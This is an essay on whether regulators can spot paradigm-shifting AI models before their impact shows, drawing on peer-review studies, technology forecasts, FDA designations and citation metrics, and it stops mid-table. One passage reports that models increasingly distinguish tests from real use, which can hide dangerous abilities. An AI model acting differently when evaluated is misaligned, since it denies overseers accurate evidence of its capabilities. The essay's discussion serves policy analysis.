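# Can regulators recognise a paradigm-shifting AI model before its impact is visible?

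## What would it mean to recognise such a model early?

Recognising a paradigm-shifting artificial intelligence (AI) model early means identifying it before its effects on the world are visible. Such a model changes what AI can do, or how developers obtain capability, so much that rules written for earlier models no longer fit. Lawmakers want to concentrate scrutiny on the few models that need it, but they must identify those models when little beyond technical facts is available. The United Nations (2026), announcing the preliminary report of its scientific panel on AI in July, described governments as making consequential decisions under great uncertainty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments may impose useless or harmful rules if they act too early, or leave people exposed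 if they wait for proof.

### Models, training and release

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from data instead of hand-written instructions. Most leading models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight. During training, an algorithm processes very large amounts of text, images or other data and adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. In the first stage, pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) point out in *Frontier AI Regulation* that this simple task produces surprisingly broad abilities. Models that can write, translate and program without specialising in any of these are called general-purpose AI. After pretraining, developers use smaller rounds of post-training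 to sharpen particular skills and shape how the model responds to people.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Inference compute is the computation a finished model uses each time it answers a query.

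A developer releases a model when it lets outsiders use it, whether through a chatbot, through an interface that other companies' software can query, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. Nobody can recall published weights. Developers often use a model internally well before releasing it.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as exam questions or programming problems, with a scoring rule. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice.

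A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Laws usually define the category by a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which extra duties apply. Researchers have used other definitions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier system as one no more than a year behind the state of the art. Anderljung and colleagues keep the term for highly capable models that *could* have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely. They chose "could" so that duties would begin before anyone knows whether a particular model is dangerous. They suggested a very large amount of training compute as a first filter, and conceded that their definition was too imprecise to write into regulation.

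### Why paradigm shifts get their name late

The phrase "paradigm shift" comes from the history of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn used "paradigm" for an achievement that a scientific community accepts as the pattern for its further work, as chemists came to accept Lavoisier's. Most scientists spend their careers extending such a pattern, work Kuhn called normal science. Sometimes scientists repeatedly fail to solve an important puzzle, lose confidence in their paradigm, and adopt a rival one. They then ask different questions and make different measurements.

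Kuhn gave reasons to expect that people will notice a paradigm shift late. At the start a new paradigm is "largely a promise of success", resting on a few incomplete examples, and its older rival may fit the available evidence just as well. Decisive demonstrations tend to come long afterwards. Foucault's pendulum, which makes the earth's rotation visible, dates from 1851, some three centuries after Copernicus. Kuhn thought that science would have had very few major revolutions if people had judged paradigms only by their problem-solving ability. This should worry anyone who relies on benchmarks, which also compare problem-solving ability. Early enthusiasm is also unreliable. Kuhn observed that people who abandon a tradition on aesthetic grounds alone often turn out to have been misled.

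After a scientific revolution, scientists rewrite the textbooks, and the new versions make the past look like a steady accumulation of results. Newton, for example, credited Galileo with a law about the force of gravity that Galileo never stated. By the time everybody agrees that something momentous happened, it is hard to recover what a well-informed person could have seen beforehand.

That evidence can be hard to interpret, as a well-known anecdote shows. On 1 July 1858 the Linnean Society of London, a natural history society, heard the papers in which Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace set out evolution by natural selection. The following May its president, Thomas Bell, said the year had brought none of the "striking discoveries which at once revolutionise" a science. The Linnean Society's *160th anniversary of the presentation of "On the tendency of Species to form Varieties"* (2018)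 presents Bell as unaware of what had begun. The Wallace Fund (2017) holds that Bell opposed evolution and probably intended a slight, in which case he understood that the papers mattered and chose to say otherwise. The botanist Joseph Hooker, who was there, remembered an awestruck silence, but he wrote this down 28 years later, when the theory's importance was well known.

Philosophers disagree about whether any revolution in Kuhn's strict sense has ever occurred, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions*. The same entry reports Kuhn's view that some revolutions take place in specialties with as few as 25 members and look like ordinary progress to outsiders. This matters for regulators, who are normally outsiders. An AI model can be paradigm-shifting even if Kuhn was wrong about science in general, because it is enough that the existing rules no longer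 fit.

### What a regulator might be looking for

Recognising a paradigm-shifting model early can mean identifying the most capable model, a new way of obtaining capability, or a model that will have large effects on society. These often occur together, so they are easy to confuse, but each can occur without the others.

A model can be the most capable available without being paradigm-shifting. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on most of the standard benchmarks that Anthropic published. It was built with the method the whole industry was using, a large pretraining run followed by post-training, and rules that suited GPT-4 suited it just as well.

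A new way of improving capability can first appear in a model that is not the best available. When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, it advised that its older GPT-4o was still the better choice for many everyday tasks. But o1-preview was an early "reasoning" model, which works through many intermediate steps before answering and so uses much more inference compute. The approach spread, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and extra inference compute, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more training. A rule that counts only training compute does not include the extra compute used for inference.

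A model can have large effects on society without a technical lead or a new method. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, ran on a model closely related to ones that software developers had been able to use for months. Its free, simple chat window probably did more to attract the public than any change in the model. The underlying model was not paradigm-shifting by this section's definition, but a government concerned with schools, jobs or misinformation would have wanted a warning.

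None of these corresponds neatly to danger either. Anderljung and colleagues describe a drug-discovery system that researchers asked for toxic molecules instead of medicines. It produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. The system was a narrow tool, far from general-purpose AI, and Anderljung and colleagues would leave such tools to more targeted regulation.

### When recognition could happen

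Before training, a developer has a plan that sets out the compute, data and training method. A plan is much easier to change than a product, but at this stage there is no model to test, so regulators must base their conclusions on what is known about earlier models.

After a model is trained but before it is used internally, usually only the developer can test it. Regulators have often treated release as the point at which risk begins. Brundage and colleagues argue against this because a model can do harm even if the developer never releases it. For instance, staff may give it access to the developer's own code and computers.

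Before release, outside testers can also examine the model if the developer gives them access. They will know far more about it than anyone did at the planning stage, but not everything. In their summary of *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager note that researchers have regularly found new abilities in existing models by giving them tools, training them a little further or rewording requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected.

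The last opportunity to recognise such a model early comes after its release but before its effects are widespread. By then, real use is producing evidence, including of accidents and misuse. This period can be short. By early 2026, a little over three years after ChatGPT appeared, almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI.

Knowledge grows from one of these moments to the next while the power to change course shrinks. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this pattern in 1980, and it is now known as the Collingridge dilemma. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his statement that early on, too little is known about a technology's harmful consequences to justify controlling it, and by the time they are apparent, control has become "costly and slow".

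Collingridge's example was the motor car. As Croy (1996) retells it in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, people in 1908 could easily have changed the design and use of cars, but they could not have foreseen the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Decades later the harms were plain, but the car was very hard to change. Part of the reason is political. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a *UCLA Law Review* essay, describes how groups with an interest in keeping a technology in use build up around it and obstruct control.

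The car's early years also show that the first visible problems with a technology may not point to later ones. Hansard's *HC Deb 15 May 1906 vol 157 c359* (1906) records that on 15 May 1906 a Cheshire member of parliament asked the responsible minister, John Burns, about the dust that cars were throwing over farmland. Burns had received many such complaints and was passing them to a Royal Commission on Motor Cars. Commercial Motor's *Royal conclusions* reports that the commission found that a well-made road gives off far less dust, and that it recommended a limit of 12 miles an hour in villages and at dangerous corners. These were sensible responses to the problems people could see, but the dust gave no indication that leaded petrol would follow.

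Collingridge proposed giving up on prediction and favouring decisions whose mistakes can be found quickly and undone at little cost. Genus and Stirling list several versions of this advice, such as keeping a range of technical options open to avoid depending on any one. Croy objects that making decisions easy to correct costs money, and that nobody can tell how much to spend on it without some forecast of how bad the mistakes will be. Croy also thinks the dilemma overstates our ignorance, since prediction comes in degrees. The consequences of the electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of the petrol car in 1908, because so much was already known about cars.

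Croy seems to have the stronger argument on this point, and most new AI models, like the electric car, closely resemble something familiar. A paradigm-shifting model is harder to forecast because it resembles its predecessors least. Forecasts about it will sometimes be right and often wrong, so it matters how often they are wrong and in which direction.

### Counting the mistakes

An early signal is anything observable before a model's effects that helps predict them. As an invented example, suppose developers train 100 large models over some period and 4 turn out to be important. The base rate, the share of all models that are important, is then 4%. Suppose also that a regulator adopts a signal that catches 3 of the 4 important models and wrongly flags 10% of the other 96.

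| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Unimportant | about 10 | about 86 | 96 |
| Total | about 13 | about 87 | 100 |

The important model that the signal did not flag is a miss, and the 9.6 unimportant models that it flagged are false alarms. Precision is the share of flagged models that prove important, here 3 ÷ 12.6, or about 24%. So although the signal catches three-quarters of the important models and wrongly flags only a tenth of the others, about three out of four of its warnings are wrong.

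The cause is the base rate. Write b for the base rate, s for the share of important models that the signal catches and f for the share of unimportant ones that it flags. Then

precision = (b × s) ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

If a signal flags 75% of the models that matter and 10% of those that don't, its precision (the share of flagged models that matter) is about 65% when 20 models in 100 matter and only about 7% when 1 in 100 does. A published success rate therefore means little to a regulator who does not know how rare important models are.

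Overall accuracy is worse than uninformative here. The signal in the example gives the right answer for about 89 of the 100 models. A regulator who never flagged anything would be right about 96 of them and would miss all four that mattered. (Whether a miss costs more than a false alarm is a separate question, and the answer affects how many false alarms are worth putting up with.)

Early recognition also depends on lead time, the interval between the signal and the first visible impact. If the regulator needs three months to arrange outside testing, and the three correct warnings come nine months, two months and one week ahead, only the first is of much use for that purpose. A signal available before training offers the longest lead time but is based on the least information.

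Training compute, benchmark results and expert judgement can all be scored this way, by their misses, precision at a realistic base rate and lead time. The score depends on what counts as "important", so a signal that is good at finding the most capable model may be poor at finding the next ChatGPT. The score also depends on hindsight, so if a regulator acts on a correct warning and the harm never happens, the warning will look like a false alarm.

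## How often have experts and institutions spotted breakthroughs in advance?

People who doubt that experts can recognise a breakthrough usually rely on anecdotes, and AI research has some good ones. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and three colleagues at Google submitted a paper on word2vec, a fast way to turn each word into a list of numbers so that words with similar meanings get similar lists. The first International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) rejected the paper for its main programme and moved it to a workshop, though Mikolov later recalled that the conference accepted around 70% of submissions that year. Within a few years word2vec was a standard part of language software. In 2023 NeurIPS, one of the field's leading conferences, gave the follow-up paper its award for lasting influence.

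*Attention Is All You Need* introduced the transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all current language models. NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2017 after favourable reviews, but gave it a poster, the ordinary slot for an accepted paper. The organisers chose about 150 other papers for talks, and one of the three best-paper awards went to a method for playing games like poker. The reviewers recognised that the transformer paper was good, but did not foresee that it would matter more than anything else at the conference.

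Stories like these are weak evidence because people choose them after learning which work proved important, and people rarely tell stories about correct rejections. To estimate how often reviewers miss important work, we also need to count the important papers they accepted. To decide whether ICLR's reviewers judged word2vec badly, we would need to know how many similar-looking papers they rejected that year and how many of those deserved rejection.

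People forget most false alarms too, though a few are famous. On 23 March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a press conference in Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature by passing a current through heavy water with a palladium electrode. Within about two weeks the state legislature set aside $5 million for the work. In early May, physicists reported at a meeting of the American Physical Society that they had failed to repeat the experiment. In November a panel advising the US Department of Energy found no convincing evidence that cold fusion would yield useful energy.

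Two years earlier the same society had held an equally excited session on ceramics that conduct electricity without resistance at unexpectedly high temperatures. Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller had reported the first of these in 1986 and won the Nobel Prize in 1987. Observers could not have told the two discoveries apart by the excitement in the room. The difference emerged when other laboratories made the ceramics work within months but could not do the same with the fusion cells.

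A fair test of experts' foresight tracks what happened to everything they judged, including the failures. Researchers have done this for journals, conferences, research grants and technology forecasts.

### What journals let through

Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero traced 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals, the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* and *The Lancet*. According to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance*, the journals accepted 62, and 757 of the 946 they rejected were published elsewhere. Editors rejected more than 700 manuscripts without sending them to outside reviewers (desk rejection).

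On average, the 62 articles the journals accepted were cited more than the 757 they rejected, and manuscripts rejected after peer review were cited more than those editors rejected without review. But the journals had rejected all 14 of the most-cited articles, 12 of them without review.

That last result has had the most attention, but it doesn't show that editors were hostile to outstanding work. The 62 accepted articles were about 8% of the 819 that eventually appeared in print. If the journals had chosen 62 of them at random, they would have accepted one of the top 14 on average, and about one time in three they would have accepted none. The figures do suggest that the editors' skill, which was real across the whole set of manuscripts, was of little help in identifying the very best. Some of the rejections may also have been sensible, since a journal for practising doctors has reason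 to decline an excellent paper on laboratory methods.

Citations measure attention from other researchers, and a prestigious journal draws attention to whatever it prints, so accepted papers might have been cited more for that reason alone. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* avoids this problem by comparing rejected papers with others in the journal that eventually published them. The rejected papers received, on average, only about 40% as many citations as the median paper there, and they fell short of the median in 93% of journals. Later researchers therefore tended to share the first reviewers' low opinion of these papers.

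Rejected papers are easier to track in economics because economists usually post drafts before publication. David Card and Stefano DellaVigna used this to follow submissions to economics journals. Clancy's *What does peer review know?* recounts their finding that papers with stronger referee recommendations were more likely to end up among the 2% most cited in the journal. Even among rejected papers, those with better reports were later cited more. The referees evidently had some ability to recognise in advance which papers would be most influential.

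Strict review may also remove some of the best work along with the worst. *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, used to have a separate track in which academy members could choose the reviewers for their own papers. Rand and Pfeiffer (2009), in *Systematic Differences in Impact across Publication Tracks at PNAS*, found that these papers received fewer citations on average than papers that had gone through standard review. But among the top 10% of papers in each track, the members' papers had the most citations. The looser filter seems to have let in more weak papers and more exceptional ones. However, academy members are unusually eminent, and their best work would probably have been highly cited under any system.

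### One conference, two committees

As programme chairs of NeurIPS in 2014, Cortes and Lawrence tested whether reviewers agreed on which papers to accept (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). They picked about a tenth of the submissions at random and sent each to two committees, which judged it independently. The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26%. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but they both accepted only 22 of the same papers. With different reviewers, about half of the papers at the conference would have been different.

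*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2021 repeat of the experiment with 882 papers, after the conference had grown more than fivefold. The two committees disagreed on 23% of the papers. Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on about 35%, so the reviewers did better than chance. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous, but the two reached opposite decisions.

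The committees agreed least on which few papers to recommend for a talk, the choice that would matter most to anyone looking for a breakthrough. One committee chose 29 papers and the other 25, with 3 in common, when chance would have given roughly one. Nearly half of the papers that one committee recommended for a talk, which the transformer paper did not get, were papers that the other wanted to reject. Beygelzimer and colleagues calculated that making the conference more selective would make its decisions more arbitrary. They add that choosing talks may be more subjective than scoring papers, because organisers also consider what a broad audience will enjoy.

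Even people who know the papers well disagree about them. When the NeurIPS 2021 organisers asked co-authors to rank the papers they had written together, the co-authors disagreed with each other about a third of the time. Reviews at ICLR seem to be similarly noisy. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates the noise in ICLR reviews from 2017 to 2025, and in its simulation, two committees with three reviewers per paper disagree at the rate NeurIPS measured in 2021.

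Agreement between two committees doesn't show that either is right. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of reviewers who accept papers according to the number of references, and who would be perfectly consistent. They therefore compared reviewers' quality scores with the citations papers had received seven years after the conference. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. This was too small to distinguish from zero. They also found 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, most of them published elsewhere, and for these the correlation was 0.22, which is weak but distinguishable from zero. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones.

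Besides scoring quality, each NeurIPS reviewer had to say whether the work could have a major impact or was unlikely to have much, which is almost exactly the question a regulator would ask. For accepted papers, the answers had a correlation of 0.16 with later citations, and two committees reading the same paper often gave different answers. The best predictor of citations was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing made reviewers more confident and also helped papers get cited. One rejected paper eventually had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

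The 0.05 may reflect how similar the accepted papers were in quality, rather than poor judgement by reviewers. These papers were the top quarter of submissions, so they differed less in quality than the full set did, and noise in the scores hides small differences. Reviewers could judge papers equally well at every level of quality and still appear unable to rank the best ones. A regulator trying to rank a handful of leading AI models would face the same difficulty, since all of them will be strong.

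### Judging plans

Grant reviewers have a harder task than journal reviewers because they assess work that nobody has done yet, like a regulator who sees only the plan for a training run. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, gives each application a percentile score that ranks it against others before the same panel. Lower scores are better, and the agency generally funds applications in order of score until the money runs out.

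The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha linked more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008 to the papers and patents that followed. They compared applicants with similar track records, institutions and fields, so that panels would get no credit for backing famous names. A score about ten percentile points worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer follow-on patents. The gap was widest for the most exceptional results, with 22% fewer papers in the top 0.1% by citations. This is the best evidence that reviewers can recognise a hit in advance. It also runs against the pattern at NeurIPS, because the panels' scores did little to predict which funded projects would produce the least-cited papers.

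Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Among these, scores accounted for about 1% of the variation in productivity. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, the scores reached 0.54 in separating grants with above-average citations from the rest. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations at all. Only grants with scores of 2 or better stood out clearly from those below them.

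Both teams are right about the data. With 100,000 grants, even a weak relationship shows up reliably in the averages, and an agency that spends billions a year can benefit from it. But someone deciding on a single application learns almost nothing from whether it scored 6 or 16. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers should pick out the best fifth, and that the agency should then choose among them by lottery or according to its priorities. New Zealand's Health Research Council already uses a lottery for one of its grant programmes.

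These results cover only funded grants. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* treats such studies as a weak test of peer review, because funded applications span only a narrow range of good scores and nobody can observe what the unfunded ones would have achieved. The panels may do better across the full range of applications than either analysis suggests.

The way agencies combine reviewers' scores may also count against unusual ideas. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, point out that agencies typically use the simple average, and that more novel proposals are less likely to get high marks from everyone. A project that two reviewers love and one thinks absurd can lose to one that all three quite like, and an official who sees only the average won't know that the reviewers disagreed.

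Reviewers can weed out weak work fairly reliably, although they also reject a few outstanding pieces. They have very little ability to rank good work. The evidence is mixed on whether they can identify the very best. NIH panels and economics referees had some success, while medical editors and NeurIPS committees had hardly any. Even the favourable results are averages over large numbers of cases. A regulator assessing a few dozen large models a year could reasonably ask experts which ones are safe to ignore, but reviewers have not shown that they can pick out a paradigm-shifting one.

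### Forecasting technologies

Some experts have tried to predict breakthroughs decades ahead, and a few researchers have later checked their predictions. In *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, written for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser found only a handful of systematic evaluations. All had serious limitations, but they are still far better evidence than a list of famous blunders.

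The best-known study of past technology forecasts concerns *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts from a range of fields to rate every item. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 statements from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020, including some from a novel, and had ten senior US Army scientists score them. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, looked up the sales of the 40 "breakthrough technologies" that MIT's *Technology Review* chose between 2001 and 2005. Shekelle and Goldman (2018), in *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts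 of Health Care Innovations*, revisited predictions that expert panels made in 2001 about heart disease and Alzheimer's disease over the following 20 years.

| Forecasts | Number | What counted as right | Share right | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovations by 2000 (made in 1967) | 100 | Experts rated it a good prediction that had come true | About 45% | Not counted |
| Military technology by 2020 (made in the 1990s) | 81 | A working system existed somewhere | 76% (average score) | Not counted |
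| "Breakthrough technologies" (chosen 2001–2005) | 40 | Annual sales above $10 billion, mostly in 2015 | 10% | At least 8 |
| Medical innovations by 2021 (made in 2001) | 17 | Experts judged the forecast close or roughly right | 88% | 3 |

The share of correct forecasts ranges from 10% to 88%, and much of the spread comes from how forecasts were scored. The Alzheimer's panel gave each of its five innovations a 30% or 40% chance of routine use by 2021. None was on course to meet that date, but the judges, some of whom had sat on the original panel, counted all five forecasts as right or roughly right because each probability was below 50%. That scoring is fair to forecasters but of little use to someone who needs warning of a breakthrough. Kott and Perconti were also lenient, counting a technology as a success if anyone in the world had built and tested it, whether or not any army had adopted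 it. Funk required large-scale commercial success, which most useful inventions never achieve.

Only Funk and the medical researchers looked for breakthroughs that had been missed. *Technology Review*'s editors had picked 4 technologies that later exceeded $10 billion in sales. Funk found 8 more they had missed, including smartphones ($400 billion in 2015) and cloud computing ($175 billion). So the magazine caught at most a third of the technologies that grew this large, and the true share is probably lower, because Funk did not try to list them all. The medical panels missed heart valve replacement through a catheter, which a French team first performed on a patient in 2002, one year after the panel met. They also missed a type of pacemaker that makes both sides of the heart beat together, although American regulators approved the first such device in 2001.

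Funk's scores also depend heavily on when sales are counted. The magazine's 2001 picks included natural language processing, the branch of computing that produced today's chatbots. Funk put its sales at between $1 billion and $5 billion, far too low to count as a success. Five years after his article, OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The editors were right about the field but about two decades early, and a prediction that early is almost as unhelpful to a regulator as a wrong one.

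Experts can often predict that a technology will arrive, but predicting when is generally harder. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) counted a forecast as a success only if the event happened no more than 30% of the forecast's length before or after the predicted date. Kott and Perconti report that, by that rule, about 38% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, and 14% of longer ones.

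Forecasts about computing were the most accurate in almost every study. Albright's panel judged about 80% of the 1967 forecasts on computers and communication correct, and 50% or fewer in every other field. The forecast that business use of computers would become pervasive was among the four rated highest, and two of the four rated lowest were about human hibernation. Among the military forecasts, those about sensing, communication and electronic warfare scored 0.87 on average, against 0.65 for weapons, armour and vehicles. Fye et al. also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate, but could not explain why from their data.

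Albright's explanation is that in 1967 computing already had a steady record of rising capability and falling cost, so forecasters could extend the trend. Funk applies the same reasoning to the magazine's failures. Its editors consulted university scientists and chose things that sounded like research fields, such as metabolomics and glycomics. The products they missed became possible as processors, memory and internet connections got cheaper at a predictable rate. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, tested 423 forecasts of ten years or more on subjects from energy to population, and found that all the methods beat uninformed guessing and that forecasts based on trends were more accurate than those based on expert opinion.

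This is encouraging for AI, which has plenty of measurable trends, but extrapolation works only while a trend continues, and a paradigm-shifting model may well break it. Trends also help predict kinds of products rather than particular ones. In 1967, people could foresee that businesses would depend on computers, but nobody could have named the machine that would start that change. A regulator deciding which model to inspect needs to identify a particular one.

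Forecasters were also far too confident. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, considers several readings of that remark and concludes that they expected nearly all of the list to come true, but only about 45% did. Muehlhauser adds that nobody polled other experts on the same items in 1967, so we can't tell whether 45% was impressive or whether any well-informed person could have matched it.

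### A regulator that labels breakthroughs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already singles out potential breakthroughs as part of its job. Under a 2012 law, it can designate a drug a Breakthrough Therapy if the drug is for a serious or life-threatening condition and preliminary evidence from patients indicates that it may be a substantial improvement over existing treatments on at least one clinically significant measure. The company applies, and the agency answers within 60 days. If the drug is designated, the company gets more advice from FDA staff and the attention of senior managers, and the agency can review parts of the approval application as they come in. The drug must still be shown to be safe and effective before the FDA approves it.

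Some of the designations were very good calls. In April 2013 Merck announced a designation for a melanoma drug now called pembrolizumab, or Keytruda. The FDA first approved it 17 months later, and by 2023 it was the best-selling medicine in the world. In August 2013 Novartis announced a designation for bimagrumab, a treatment for a muscle-wasting disease, but the drug failed in a large trial in 2016.

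By 2024 the FDA's main drug centre had received about 1,500 requests for breakthrough therapy designation and granted nearly 600, more than half of which had led to an approval. That is a high success rate for experimental drugs, most of which never reach the market, although the agency's extra help may account for part of it. The FDA has rescinded far fewer designations. It can do so when later results disappoint or when a competitor raises the standard. In early 2015 Merck disclosed that the agency intended to withdraw the designation for its hepatitis C combination, because rival drugs that cured most patients had reached the market. A label that depends on comparison with the best available alternative goes out of date, as would a legal definition of frontier AI models.

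Whether designated drugs are better than others is less clear. Thomas Hwang and colleagues (*Journal of Clinical Oncology*, 2018) compared the 58 new cancer drugs that the FDA approved between 2012 and 2017, 25 of which had the designation. The designated drugs took 5.2 years to reach the market, compared with 7.1 for the others. In solid tumours, they held the disease back for a median of 8.6 months longer than the comparison treatment, compared with 4.0 months for the other drugs, but there were so few trials that the difference could have been due to chance. Tumours responded at about the same rate in both groups, and designated drugs were no more likely to work in a new way. The study leaves out drugs that failed before approval, so it cannot show how well the designation predicts which drugs will succeed.

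In a 2020 *BMJ* study, Hwang and other colleagues came closer to counting misses and false alarms. They took drugs that the FDA had approved between 2007 and 2017 and looked up how independent assessors in Canada and Europe had rated their value to patients. About 31% of the rated drugs had high value. The FDA had put 82% of these through at least one of its expedited programmes, which include the breakthrough designation and several older, broader schemes. It had also expedited 46% of the drugs rated lower, so fewer than half of the expedited drugs were of high value.

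The FDA achieved this with patient results, the legal power to demand more, and companies that wanted the label for its benefits. It was also looking for something fairly common. If an AI regulator had an equally accurate screen, and 4 in 100 models were important, only about 7% of the models it flagged would be important.

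## Can novelty and disruption metrics flag a breakthrough when it appears?

Researchers have built formulas that score a paper or patent from its citations or wording, whereas peer reviewers, forecasters and drug regulators have to read about a case before they can judge it. A formula can score every document in a database, including the failures that people forget, so its misses and false alarms are easier to count. Novelty metrics measure how unusual a document's combination of sources or words is, and anyone can compute them on the day it appears. Disruption metrics depend on what later authors cite, so they can't be computed until citations accumulate.

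### Unusual combinations

Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, analysed 17.9 million papers, treating a new idea as a new combination of old ones. They listed the journals that each paper cited and looked at every pair. Some pairs are rare only because both journals are small, so the team compared each pair with chance. A computer shuffled the citations between papers many times, and they compared the real number of times a pair occurred with the numbers in the shuffled versions:

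z = (real count − average shuffled count) ÷ standard deviation of the shuffled counts

If a pair of journals actually occurs 40 times, but 100 times on average after shuffling, with a standard deviation of 20, its z-score is −3, which means authors combine the two much less often than chance would suggest.

A paper that cites 30 journals has 435 journal pairs, so the team reduced each paper's z-scores to two numbers. The median measures how conventional the paper is overall, and the 10th percentile measures how unusual its oddest pairs are. Most papers are very conventional. *How Atypical Combinations of Scientific Ideas Are Related to Impact*, a book chapter on the same data, reports that fewer than 4% of papers from the 1980s and 1990s had a median below zero.

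Uzzi and colleagues found that papers citing mostly very conventional pairs of journals, plus a few unusual pairs, were twice as likely to be among the top 5% most cited. That is still only a roughly 10% chance, so a regulator who flagged every paper with this profile would be wrong about nine times in ten.

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan used a stricter test in *Bias against novelty in science* (2017). They searched 1,056,936 articles published in 2001 for pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. A new pair counted for more when the two journals were usually cited alongside different sets of journals. Highly novel papers were more likely to end up among the 1% most cited, but their citation counts also varied more, and over the first few years they were less likely to be among the most cited. Someone who tested this metric against early citations would probably conclude that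 it didn't work. According to NBER's *Bias against Novelty in Science* (2016), evaluators who rely on short citation windows and prominent journals may overlook novel work.

### Sleeping beauties

In 2004 Anthony van Raan called a paper a "sleeping beauty" if it goes almost unnoticed for a long time and then suddenly attracts attention. Qing Ke and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science*, measured how long and how completely papers go unnoticed. They plotted each paper's citations per year and drew a straight line from its count in the year of publication to its peak. For each year they took the gap between the line and the actual count, and divided it by that year's citations (or by 1 if there were none). The sum of these ratios is large when a paper receives almost no citations for decades and then a great many.

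"Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science" examined 22 million papers and found no clear boundary between sleeping beauties, which go largely unnoticed for years before attracting many citations, and the rest. The delay before recognition varied continuously. Many of the delayed papers were eventually taken up in a different discipline. In 1958 William Hummers and Richard Offeman published a recipe for making graphite oxide. Citations took off about half a century later, after physicists had isolated graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, and chemists wanted a cheap way to make something similar. A formula applied in 1958 could not have detected the recipe's later importance, because graphene had not yet been isolated.

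### Waiting for later work

Some metrics try to avoid this problem by looking at what came afterwards. In *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2021) compared the wording of US patents going back to 1840. They gave more weight to words that few earlier patents had used, and scored each patent by dividing its similarity to later patents by its similarity to earlier ones. A breakthrough is therefore a patent that differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones.

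The half of this score that compares a patent with earlier ones is available immediately. But an eccentric patent that nobody ever follows will also differ from earlier patents, and only the comparison with later patents can separate it from a breakthrough. Kelly and colleagues used ten years of later patents in their main version.

The best-known metric of this kind is the disruption index, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith devised for patents in 2017. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans applied it to scientific papers two years later. When a paper replaces earlier work, later authors tend to cite it without citing its sources. When it extends earlier work, they tend to cite both. The formula is

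index = (n_i − n_j) ÷ (n_i + n_j + n_k)

and it runs from −1 to 1. High scores are supposed to mark disruptive work, and negative scores work that consolidates what was already there. Here are the counts for an invented paper:

| Count | Later papers that cite | After one year | After eight years |
|---|---|---|---|
| n_i | the paper but none of its references | 3 | 60 |
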